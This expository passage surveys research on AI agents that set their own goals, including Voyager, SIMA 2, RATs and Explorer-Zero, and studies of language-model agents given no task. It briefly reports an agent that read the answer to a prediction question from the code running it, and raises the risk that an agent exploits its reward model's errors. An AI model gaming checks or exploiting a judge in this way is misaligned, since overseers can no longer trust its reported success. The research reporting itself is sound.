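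MAGELLAN, by Gaven and colleagues, replaces the separate record for each goal with a model that predicts the agent's success on any goal. The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters. A second copy of Flan-T5 reads the goal and a description of the scene. For example, the goal might be "Grow lion" and the scene might contain water, a carrot seed, a baby lion and a baby cow. A small output network turns the second copy's internal representation of this text into a probability of success, C(g).

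After an attempt with outcome r (1 for success, 0 for failure), training lowers the cross-entropy loss

−[r ln C(g) + (1 − r) ln(1 − C(g))].

If the model predicted a 0.8 chance of success, the loss is 0.22 when the agent succeeds and 1.61 when it fails, so confident mistakes change the model most. Training uses the 5,000 most recent episodes and favours the newest, because older outcomes come from when the agent was less skilled.

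To estimate progress, the system also stores earlier versions of the predictor's weights. It runs the current version and one from about 100 updates earlier on the same goal:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

When the agent succeeds at growing carrots, the resulting weight update also raises its predicted success at growing tomatoes. The earlier version of the weights still gives a low prediction, so the agent can detect progress on a goal it has never practised. It chooses goals in proportion to their estimated progress, except for a share chosen at random, which falls from 100% to 20% during training.

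### The Little-Zoo experiments

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text game with a chain of dependent skills. The agent grows a plant by bringing water to a seed, a herbivore by bringing it a grown plant, and a carnivore by bringing it a grown herbivore. The shortest solutions take four, seven and ten actions, compared with two for grasping an object. In a set of 25,000 combinations of instruction and scene, 20,000 are impossible and only 32 involve growing a carnivore.

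The four baselines estimate absolute progress. Two test the agent separately from practice, either on every goal or on a sample from each expert-defined group. The other two use only results from practice, recorded for each goal or for each group. The experts put all the impossible goals in one group and only achievable goals in the others. This helps the two group-based methods a great deal, because identifying the impossible goals is much of the problem.

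Gaven and colleagues first checked MAGELLAN's predictions during 50,000 episodes of training, with sets of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals. Its errors were about as small as those of the methods that used expert-defined groups of goals, and it needed no test episodes. But they measured the errors against each group's average success rate, so this check doesn't show how accurate the predictions are for individual goals.

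Next they trained agents for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. They left out the two methods that test the agent separately, which needed too much compute. Only MAGELLAN's agents mastered every achievable category without expert groups. Agents with a separate record for each goal tended to get stuck on one type of goal before moving to the next, and never mastered carnivores. Agents with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN's, mainly because they made their random choices among groups. Only one in five of those choices went to an impossible goal, compared with four in five of MAGELLAN's.

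The researchers also compared predicted and actual success rates on goals the agents had never trained on. The table gives the average error over training.

| Goal | MAGELLAN | Record for each goal | Record for each expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

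The method that keeps a separate record for each goal has no data on a new goal, so it always predicts failure on new goals. It is right about carnivores only because its agents never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN's error on carnivores is large because its agents learned to grow them in the training scenes but didn't transfer the skill to new scenes as well as MAGELLAN predicted.

An agent that invents goals also has to handle new ones as they are added. To imitate this, Gaven and colleagues took one MAGELLAN training run, replaced all its goals at ten different points, and continued training from each point for another 50,000 episodes with each method. The results depended on what the agent was learning when the goals were replaced. At 50,000 episodes, it had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no other measurable progress, so MAGELLAN had no advantage, and expert groups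 found the next skill sooner. At 150,000 episodes, the agent was learning to grow carnivores, and MAGELLAN carried on with the new carnivore goals about as well as the expert groups did and better than the other methods. When the goals were replaced near the end of training, agents that chose goals at random or kept a record for each goal got worse and didn't recover. All the new goals belonged to the old categories, so the experiment doesn't show how MAGELLAN would handle a new kind of goal.

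The researchers also tested whether the language model's existing knowledge was enough to estimate learning progress. When they froze the model and trained only the small output network, agents got no further than growing plants. When the predictor and the agent shared the same trainable weights, agents learned to grow herbivores but not carnivores. Only the version with separate trainable weights mastered everything. This makes sense because success in Little-Zoo can depend on a single word. Two scene descriptions may be almost identical, but nothing will grow in a scene that lacks water. Before training, the model's representation of the goals had no visible structure. By the end, it grouped impossible goals partly by which object was missing.

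### Goals that need long practice

MAGELLAN can detect progress on a goal before the agent practises it, but only if the agent is getting better at something similar. Otherwise the agent has to find the goal by chance. If it chooses goals at random 20% of the time, and 32 of the 25,000 goals are carnivore goals, it will randomly pick one of them about once in 3,900 episodes. Finding a useful goal by chance is even harder in the complete set of Little-Zoo goals, because 92% are impossible. Gaven and colleagues lowered the proportion of impossible goals for their experiments because random exploration was otherwise too slow to find goals with progress in the computing time available. Goals that an agent invents freely might include an even higher proportion of impossible ones.

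Picking the right goal is also not enough if success needs a long series of correct actions. Suppose making a pickaxe takes 30 actions and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. It then succeeds about once in 800 attempts, and its progress looks like zero for a long time. If it could instead make the pickaxe using three skills that each work 90% of the time, it would succeed in 73% of attempts.

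HERAKLES, by Carta and colleagues, builds up such skills during training. Its language model has seven billion parameters, while the smaller network that carries out the skills has only two million. At first the language model can rely only on elementary actions. When it completes a goal such as "make wood pickaxe" through a series of subgoals, the small network trains on each segment of the resulting actions as an example of its subgoal, and on the whole sequence as an example of making a pickaxe. Once the small network can reliably make a pickaxe by itself, the language model can use that skill as a single step towards a harder goal. Carta and colleagues call this compiling a skill.

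A predictor like MAGELLAN's determines which skills to offer. At each choice, it estimates the probability C that the small network will achieve a goal from the current situation and includes the goal in the list of options with probability max(C, ε). The small constant ε gives every goal some chance of being included. Without it, a goal with a low estimate would never get practice, and its estimate would stay low.

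In Crafter, with 17 goals, 250,000 steps and five runs, the other methods learned faster at first but levelled off after the easy goals, while HERAKLES kept improving. At its best, HERAKLES made a stone pickaxe, while another method that started with skills learned from demonstrations got no further than placing a table. But a language model that chose elementary actions directly made a wooden pickaxe 75% of the time, compared with 47% for HERAKLES. All the methods used MAGELLAN to select their training goals, so these results concern the value of compiling skills, not of measuring progress. Compiling also doesn't help with the first success, because the agent still has to find a working combination of skills once before it can learn from it.

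### Whether people follow their own progress

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people use learning progress when they choose what to practise. They analysed the choices of 382 adults who guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. The monsters belonged to four families. In the easiest family, one visible feature varied and it determined the answer. The second added an irrelevant feature, and the third required combining two features. In the fourth, the answers were random. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants made 250 guesses, choosing the family each time. Half were told to learn as much as possible for a test, and the others could do as they liked.

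Ten and colleagues modelled the attraction of each family as

U = w₁ × (recent success rate) + w₂ × (recent change in success rate),

and fitted the two weights to each person's choices. The model with both terms fitted better than a model with either term alone for about 71% of the people preparing for a test and 74% of the others. The average weight on progress was close to zero, however, and it varied widely between people. The results therefore show that progress influenced many people's choices, but not that most people sought it out.

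Among people whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought a low success rate. The second group spent more time on the random family, as a schedule based on difficulty would. People preparing for a test also spent more of their guesses on the random family than the others did (37% compared with 23%). People were sorted by strategy after the fact, so better learners may have been more likely to follow their progress.

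In other experiments, learning progress and novelty both influenced what people chose to explore. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children guessed where characters were hiding and could switch between characters freely. They tended to choose characters that were newer to them and on which they could make more progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, also by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, people stayed longer with a sequence of events while they were making progress on it. When they moved on, the progress they could expect from each sequence influenced which one they picked next. This expected progress is closer to the future progress that artificial agents can only approximate. But Ten and colleagues' participants had just four activities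 and could keep track of each one separately, so their experiment doesn't show how people estimate progress across thousands of possible goals.

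## Agents that propose, attempt and check their own tasks in open worlds

MAGELLAN chooses well among thousands of goals, but researchers listed those goals and the game's code checked the results. A system can also handle the whole process itself, with one component proposing a task, another attempting it and a third checking the outcome, which then influences the next proposal. LMA3 did this in a small text-based kitchen, and other systems have done it in open-ended video games, robot simulators and simulated phone apps.

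### Voyager and its library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game with no set objective. The prompt gives GPT-4 the aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible. It also lists what the character is carrying, what it can see, and which tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 replies with the next task.

GPT-4 then writes a program that controls the character. The system runs the program, and GPT-4 revises it using any error messages and feedback from the game, such as a note that the character needs two more planks. A second instance of GPT-4 reads the task and the character's state, decides whether the attempt succeeded, and suggests a correction if it didn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, the system moves on to another task.

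Voyager saves each program that passes the check to a skill library. For each new task, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are most relevant and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4's weights never change, so Voyager keeps what it learns in the library and the task history.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It made wooden tools after 6 rounds on average, while AutoGPT, the best of the others, needed 92. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of three runs. But the other agents were designed for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft.

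The tests that removed parts of Voyager are more informative. With a random curriculum, Voyager found 93% fewer items, because many tasks came before it was ready for them. Without self-verification, it found 73% fewer. Without the skill library, it still made iron tools (after 29 rounds instead of 21), but its progress later levelled off and it never made a diamond tool. The library also helped AutoGPT, another agent, which failed all four test tasks in a new world by itself but completed three of them at least once with the library.

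Voyager had a lot of help. GPT-4 had probably read a great deal about Minecraft, and the software described the game's state in text. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), the curriculum prompt also focuses on collecting resources, from wood to diamond. Voyager needed people to judge its work when it built a house, because the version of GPT-4 it used couldn't process images.

### SIMA 2: learning a new game from the screen

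*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a small Gemini model trained mostly on recordings of people playing other games, so it starts a new game with general gaming skills.

To practise without people, the agent works with two other Gemini models. One, the task setter, watches the game and gives instructions that the agent can probably carry out from its current position. The other, the reward model, scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with marks for completing the task and for avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts.

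This assumes that a model can judge gameplay it couldn't produce itself. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the tasks in ten training environments. The assumption is still reasonable, since recognising that a campfire has gone out doesn't require skill at playing the game.

The first test was in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. The SIMA Team used a fixed list of tasks so that a change in score would reflect improvement and not the choice of tasks. The list included gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At first the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated practice and training it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours.

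The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds because the same Gemini reward model scored both, and only the agent had trained to raise that score. The team had adjusted the scoring prompt until the model's scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of paired recordings. That doesn't measure how often the model misjudged later attempts, when the agent had had more opportunity to exploit its mistakes. Elsewhere in the paper, the team used programs to check tasks in ASKA, and similar checks on the improved agent would have been better evidence.

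In a second test, the task setter chose the tasks. Its prompt directed it towards skills that matter for progress in the game, such as crafting and building, and the agent's scores showed which skills were weak. ASKA's crafting menu differs from those in the training games, and the agent learned to use it after the task setter concentrated on it. People then instructed the agent to advance through a new game. Within an hour it built a shelter, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. This result doesn't depend on Gemini's scores, because the game shows whether a shelter has been built. But it is a demonstration rather than a measured success rate, and it tests an agent that follows people's instructions.

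The team also used Genie 3, a neural network that generates explorable, photorealistic worlds from a text description or a starting image. The agent practised in city scenes, mostly on finding things, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. The reward model again provided the scores, and a network also generated the world. ASKA has fixed rules that can block an impossible action. Genie 3 is probably less likely to expose a mistaken task, because it shows whatever it predicts should come next.

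SIMA 2 still has trouble with precise control, complex scenes, and long tasks that require many steps and checks on whether it has reached its goal. Its memory is short because it must respond quickly.

### Robots that play before they work

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied Voyager's idea of a code library to robot arms. Its system, RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), plays in a simulator for 50 rounds before people give it any tasks. In each round, a language model suggests several tasks based on the scene, the skills in the library and recent attempts. The system picks the one with the highest product of novelty and feasibility.

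Novelty is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over the pairs of objects and skills that a task involves, where n is the number of times the robot has already tried that pair. Feasibility is

F = 4r(1 − r),

where r is the average estimated success rate of the skills the task requires. F is 1 when r is 0.5, and 0 when r is 0 or 1. To avoid relying on a lucky success, the system uses the lower end of a confidence interval for each skill's success rate. This also makes it keep practising skills that it may have mastered. A skill that has worked five times out of five gets an estimate of only about 0.57, which is close to the ideal value.

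In one round, the robot faced a cabinet with a partly open drawer, a black cloth and a tissue box. The valid suggestions were all new combinations with a novelty of 1, so the choice between them depended on feasibility.

| Suggested task | Estimated success rate r | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 0.05 (no matching skill) | 0.19 |
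| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 (5 successes in 12 uses) | 0.62 |

The robot tried to lift the tissue box and failed four times. The estimate described the robot's general lifting skill, not how hard this box was to grip. The failures were still useful because they led the system to draft a function that moves the grip towards an object's centre.

During an attempt, language models write the control code, check the plan against the scene, and use images to judge each step. The system uses the simulator's exact test of success if there is one, and otherwise has a model judge success. After a success, the system extracts general functions from the code and stores them.

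Zhang, Ge and colleagues then froze the library and tested it on 60 new tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a simulator where the robot had also played. They compared their full system with a simpler coding agent.

| Skills available | Simpler agent | Full RATs system |
|---|---|---|
| No skills from play | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Skills from random play | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Skills from play guided by the score | 32.3% | 44.3% |

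The main reported gain, from 23.2% to 43.8% in a larger set of trials, comes from both play and better planning, checking and retrying. Guided play alone adds eight or nine points. The simpler agent reached only 26.0% when given extra attempts that used as much computation as the play, so practising beforehand was a better use of that computation.

Some skills also worked in another simulator, where they raised the simpler agent's success rate from 40.3% to 49.1%. On a real arm, the agent succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts at simple cube tasks with the skills and 24 of 80 without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The evidence is stronger for two further tasks, swapping cubes and closing a drawer, where skills from play in a different simulator raised successes from 2 to 15 out of 60.

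### Proposing a task by doing it first

RATs estimates whether a task is feasible before anyone has done it. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer instead carries out each task before giving it to a second model, the solver. The proposer and solver are both language models, and they take turns training with reinforcement learning.

Suppose the proposer explores a simulated kitchen and finds an apple in the fridge. It declares that it will put the apple on the table, takes the apple out, and marks the removal as a completed subtask. Then it puts the apple on the table and writes a sentence describing the final task. The system saves the state of the kitchen after the subtask and again at the end. The solver starts from the original kitchen, sees only the sentence, and succeeds if it makes the same changes as the proposer.

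The proposer's actions prove that the task is feasible, because the solver can take the same actions from the same starting state to reach the required result. A model that reads only a general description of the environment could propose a task that requires an apple that isn't there. The proof holds only if the environment responds the same way each time. It also doesn't show that the written instruction matches the result. If the proposer puts the apple on the table but writes "put the apple on the shelf", a solver that follows the instruction fails. Liu and colleagues discard tasks that name objects or apps absent from the proposer's attempt, but that wouldn't catch this error if the proposer had come across the shelf.

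The solver tries each task several times. If a share p of its attempts succeed, the proposer receives a reward of 1 − |2p − 1|, which is 1 when half succeed and 0 when all or none do. It also gets small bonuses for declaring subtasks and for using different kinds of action.

The solver earns 1 for completing the task, and otherwise the share of subtasks it completed. Partial rewards help because the training method compares attempts within a group, and it can't improve the solver when they all earn the same reward. If the solver succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail about 66% of the time. With subtasks, an attempt that got the apple out of the fridge still ranks above one that never found it. By the end of training on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, about 22% of attempts earned nothing, compared with 39% without subtasks.

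Liu and colleagues also tested the solver in ALFWorld, a text-based household, and in the text game ScienceWorld. They used models with four billion parameters in those two environments and models with 30 billion in AppWorld.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 7.0% | 25.2% |
| Self-Challenging, the best rival method without human tasks | 66.4% | 35.7% | 51.9% |
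| Explorer-Zero | 85.1% | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| Tasks written by people | 95.7% | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Explorer-Zero, then tasks written by people | 98.6% | 63.3% | 69.2% |

These figures come from each benchmark's own tests, so the solver can't have achieved them just by satisfying the proposer's checks. They are the strongest evidence from the four systems that an agent can learn useful skills from tasks it generates. The combined training in the last row included 200 more steps of practice, which may explain some of its advantage over training on human tasks alone.

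During training, the proposer's exploration fell from about 14 turns per task to about 7, and the average number of subtasks it declared rose from 0.8 to 2.3. Its tasks became more interconnected but did not cover a wider range of apps, which may be a sign of narrowing. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Leap* that agents trained only to complete tasks explore narrowly and repetitively, and they recommend rewarding exploration directly. Explorer-Zero's bonus for different kinds of action is a mild version of this.

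### Tasks that teach too little

A system that proposes its own tasks can report a high success rate by proposing easy ones. Voyager discourages this only through its prompt and its record of completed tasks. SIMA 2's task setter looks for tasks that the agent can probably do, which favours easy ones, but information about weak skills favours harder ones. The ASKA experiments don't isolate the effect of that information.

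The formulas in RATs and Explorer-Zero penalise tasks that the agent always completes. For the simpler agent in the RATs experiments, combining novelty and feasibility made play much more useful than random practice, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. In Explorer-Zero, an easy task can still earn the bonus for subtasks, so the proposer might add pointless steps. Liu and colleagues reject tasks with duplicate subtasks. They also found that a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task with the bonus than without it.

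A success rate of 50% can also mean that the task is unclear. If "put the apple away" could mean the fridge or the cupboard, a solver that guesses will succeed about half the time. Explorer-Zero's formula would give this task the highest reward for difficulty, although more practice wouldn't make the instruction clearer. Measuring learning progress would reveal the problem, as it does with the jungle planks in Minecraft.

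### When the proposer and the verifier make the same mistake

A separate judge offers little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the task setter. Suppose each misreads the screen in one task out of ten, for example by taking a food silo for a rain collector. Both will be wrong in about one task in a hundred if their errors are independent, but in one in ten if they always misread the same screens. In SIMA 2, the task setter, the agent and the judge all derive from Gemini. If all three mistook the silo for a rain collector, the agent could receive a high score for walking to the silo, and training would reinforce the error.

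The environment exposes some mistakes. Voyager's curriculum occasionally proposed crafting a copper sword, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. No program can craft one, so this kind of error mainly wastes a few rounds. But the game gives no error message when the agent does something valid that doesn't match the task. Voyager's verifier also rejected some real successes, such as when it failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

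Explorer-Zero provides the closest thing to a measurement. In one version, the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, and the most common final state among the solver's attempts was used as the correct answer. If most attempts made the same mistake, the wrong final state was therefore treated as correct. The table compares this version with one in which the proposer carried out the task. Neither version included rewards for subtasks.

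| Source of the task and the correct answer | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task written without exploring, most common result | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Task carried out by the proposer, its own result | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |

On ScienceWorld, the version that relied on the most common result scored below the untrained model's 7.0%. Both the tasks and the way of checking them differ in this comparison, so shared mistakes may explain only part of the difference.

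RATs relies less on language models by using the simulator's tests where it can. In LIBERO-PRO, however, a language model also writes the task specification that the simulator tests. The system checks that the specification is valid and uses the right objects, but a valid specification can still require the wrong result. Zhang, Ge and colleagues list the system's heavy reliance on models that judge from images as a limitation.

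The error rates of the text-based judges discussed earlier don't show how serious this problem is, because a judge may do worse on tasks proposed by its own model. To measure this, researchers could have people recheck a random sample of accepted attempts and count how often the proposer and the judge made the same mistake. The comparison of OMNI-EPIC's success tests with human verdicts is a start, but it measured only the tests' errors.

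### Mistakes that become skills

If a verifier wrongly accepts an attempt, the system may store it as a skill and reuse it in later tasks. Voyager adds a program to its library after one positive verdict, so a single mistake can put a faulty program into later prompts. Voyager performs much worse without self-verification, which shows how much it depends on these verdicts, but this result doesn't measure how many faulty programs the verifier accepts.

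RATs labels new skills experimental, promotes them to verified if they succeed in at least half of three or more uses, and hides them from later plans if they succeed in at most a fifth of ten or more uses. The system can be slow to retire a poor skill. One grasping function was still labeled verified after 16 uses, despite a 25% success rate. The system had retired it by the end of play, after 6 successes in 26 uses. A skill's record also seems to depend on whether the whole task succeeded, so a mistake elsewhere in the plan can count against a good function.

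A skill that works can still lower an agent's success if the agent uses it for the wrong task. In MolmoSpaces, the other simulator that RATs played in, skills from play raised the full system's average success from 32.8% to 38.0%. But its success at picking up objects fell from 45% to 37%, and the simpler agent's fell from 23% to 14%. Zhang, Ge and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend better ways of choosing which skills to retrieve.

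SIMA 2 and Explorer-Zero store what they learn in network weights, where errors are harder to find than in a library of programs. A person can read a faulty grasping function and correct or delete it. If an agent has learned from a mistaken reward to walk to the food silo instead of the rain collector, someone has to notice the behaviour, and correcting it usually requires more training with a judge that can tell the two apart.

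## What language-model agents do when they are given no task

Voyager and the other systems that train on their own tasks have a component that proposes tasks, using instructions or a formula to choose good ones. In other experiments, researchers have given a pretrained language model tools, memory and time, let it choose what to do, and recorded what it did. The model's weights stayed fixed, and no reward or practice schedule guided it.

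### Ten cycles with a memory and an operator

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, though its tools only let it store memories and send messages to a human operator. In each cycle, the agent reasoned, used its tools and wrote a note to itself, which became the input for the next cycle. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

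| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Built a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

One o3 agent designed a variant of an algorithm modelled on ant colonies. It could not run the code it wrote, but it found four bugs by working through it step by step. A Gemini agent predicted it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes.

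GPT-5, o3 and Opus each followed one pattern in all three runs, while Grok followed a different one each time. Three runs per model is a small sample. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, between 0 and 0.2. Low temperatures tend to make repeated runs more alike, but they don't explain why the models differed from one another.

The set-up probably encouraged introspection, since the agents had no files or world to explore. The operator may have influenced them too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent chose "emergence" as its first topic. Opus, Sonnet and Gemini, which studied themselves in every run, averaged 5.3 to 8.3 messages per run, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for o3. Szeider considers training on human text the most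 plausible explanation for all three patterns.

### An agent that must write its own task

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) makes task generation an explicit stage. Its agent uses Qwen3-4B, a small model, and can run code and read and write files. At the start of each run, the agent writes itself a task, taking into account a memory file from earlier runs. It then attempts the task and saves a summary. The paper describes what the agent did but gives no success rates.

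The agent was good at carrying out tasks. It followed long instructions involving several files and solved the tasks it set itself. When a user asked what the next user query would be, the agent found the program that was running it and read the answer from a list in the code.

The agent was much worse at choosing what to do. Left alone for several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data. The agent sometimes saved a result without the task that had produced it, then set itself the same task again. Its tasks were most varied when it saved the task, the actions and the outcome together. Users could steer it towards more novel tasks, but it didn't save their feedback, so the effect didn't last.

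### Reading the files and leaving it at that

An agent given no task may do no work even when there is plenty available. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing plans, which contained gaps and pending decisions. In 1,800 runs with open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want.", agents opened the records 97% of the time but produced a document or a task of their own in only 19% of runs. In 80% of runs, they wrote no file and continued until the turn or time limit, often rereading files. When the prompt asked for a short summary, 86% of runs produced something.

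Most of the models were small or fairly old, and the agents couldn't ask a user questions. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32% of its open-ended runs, whereas it studied itself in all three of Szeider's runs. The two results don't conflict, because the studies used different tools and prompts and had different criteria for what counted as doing something.

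### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?* tested a more capable model in a world with more to do. Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding assistant Claude Code, controlled a body on a simulated island. The researchers built the island for the study, so the model can't have read about it in training. The island has raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent receives a text description of the scene and can move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

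Each of 13 agents ran for 30 hours. Every hour, the island and the agent's conversation reset, but the agent kept its files, including a record of events and a list of what it had learned. The prompt set no task and didn't mention play, but a persona file described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic request to continue doing whatever it wanted.

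The agents built towers, climbed platforms, bowled with the rock and arranged cubes into constellations. One drew a figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, checking its list of earlier figures to avoid repeats. Another celebrated juggling two blocks for 50 cycles, then noticed that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single throw takes to come down. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

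The researchers then set four goals that the agents hadn't known about. They compared the experienced agents with 13 new ones that used the same model but had empty memory files, allowing one hour per goal.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of experience | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
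| Put objects on the island's highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

These goals were close to what the agents had already chosen to do. Eight agents, for example, had climbed to the highest point. But both groups used the same model weights, so the difference must come from the files.

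The researchers deleted some of the agents' notes to find out which ones mattered. The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers removed every mention of this from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on the other goals didn't change. Another agent had wrongly noted that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

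Six agents discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher. The researchers didn't know this was possible, because the coding model that wrote the simulation had added the rule without being asked. When the researchers removed one agent's notes on the trick, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point. They edited the files of only three agents they had selected, so the edits show that notes can preserve a skill, but not how often they do.

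### Does this count as play?

The paper draws four signs of play from the literature: unnecessary rules and obstacles, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity for its own sake. The philosopher Bernard Suits held that voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles is what defines playing a game. One island agent set itself such an obstacle when it decided to circle a monument by jumping between eight cubes without touching the ground. The series of 25 drawings clearly shows repetition with variation. Another agent laid out the cubes as a clock face and, at 16:00, went to stand where the hour hand would point, which is a reasonable example of make-believe.

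It is much harder to show that an agent does something for its own sake. Chu and Schulz compared how children did errands as a favour and as a game. A similar test could show whether an island agent drops its extra rules when someone needs the result. In the island study, the researchers looked for signs of play only in the free runs, where a language model scored the transcripts. The word "voluntary" may also overstate the agent's freedom, since it receives a message asking it to continue every time it stops.

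The behaviour therefore looks like play from the outside, but the paper leaves open whether the agent experiences any fun. Asking the agent wouldn't settle that. Szeider had all six models rate the runs in his study for signs of experience on a ten-point scale, and the same run could score from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it.

### What curiosity would require

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore "stochastically" and not out of curiosity. A language model computes p_θ(next word | context), where θ stands for its weights. A higher temperature changes how the system samples from this distribution, and new observations change the context, but the function itself stays the same. Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it does four things:

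1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. It improves those predictions using what it observes as it goes along.
3. It chooses actions because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context.

Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to investigate. By this standard Voyager isn't curious, because nothing in it scores predictions about the game. WorldLLM, which the paper cites as a positive example, meets all four conditions without changing its weights. It keeps written hypotheses about how its world responds and chooses actions according to how wrong its predictions are.

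Szeider's agents met few of these conditions because they had almost no environment to predict. The Gemini agent made a prediction about its own behaviour, but Amayuelas and colleagues exclude predictions of that kind. Nachkov and colleagues' agent chose its own tasks, but it learned little from tasks it could already do, such as writing a leap-year checker.

The island agents come closest. One reasoned that if a thrown block takes on the thrower's speed, a throw made while falling should not go as high. It tested this and was right. The agents' notes survived the hourly resets, and deleting a note removed the skill. This is close to the test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose for lasting improvement, though theirs measures prediction accuracy instead of task success.

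No experiment shows that the island agents acted in order to learn. The proposed test offers an agent two actions that are equally useful for its task, but one is more informative. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when researchers switch off its reward for learning. The island agents have no separate reward for learning to switch off. The agent that ran the falling experiment spent most of its second 15 hours laying patterns on the ground, which probably taught it little about the island.

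One objection is that a model's predictions can improve as its context fills with observations, even if its weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the first two conditions, but not the other two by itself. The island agents' files largely meet the condition about lasting improvement, so the remaining doubt is mainly about why they chose their actions. For systems whose inner workings can't be inspected, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend concluding that curiosity "has not been demonstrated". That conclusion fits the island agents better than the claim that they explore at random, because what they wrote down changed what they did later.

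### Preference, habit or prompt

Suppose an island agent arranges its cubes into a butterfly. It could have a *preference* for drawing, in which case it would choose drawing under many different prompts and give up something else to do it. It could be following a *habit from training text*, where drawing is a likely continuation of a story about someone with a few blocks and time to fill. Or it could be showing an *effect of the prompt*, including the automatic messages and memory files the model receives. These explanations overlap, since a preference could also come from training, but they predict different results when researchers change the conditions.

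Researchers can test the prompt's effect by changing its wording and keeping everything else the same. When five island agents ran without the persona file and with a much shorter system prompt, the range of their activities didn't clearly change, so the persona probably isn't the main cause. But these agents kept the memory templates, which call for the agent to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them, and this may encourage experiments. The hourly resets also mattered. Without them, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

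Prompts had mixed effects elsewhere. When Kozachek and Srivastava gave nine of their models the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," 19% of runs produced something, compared with 17% for the open-ended prompts. Nachkov and colleagues' agent explored its files only if the system prompt encouraged it, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) describes three task agents, including Claude Code, that depended more on outside instructions, since everything they did in idle periods came from schedules that users had set up.

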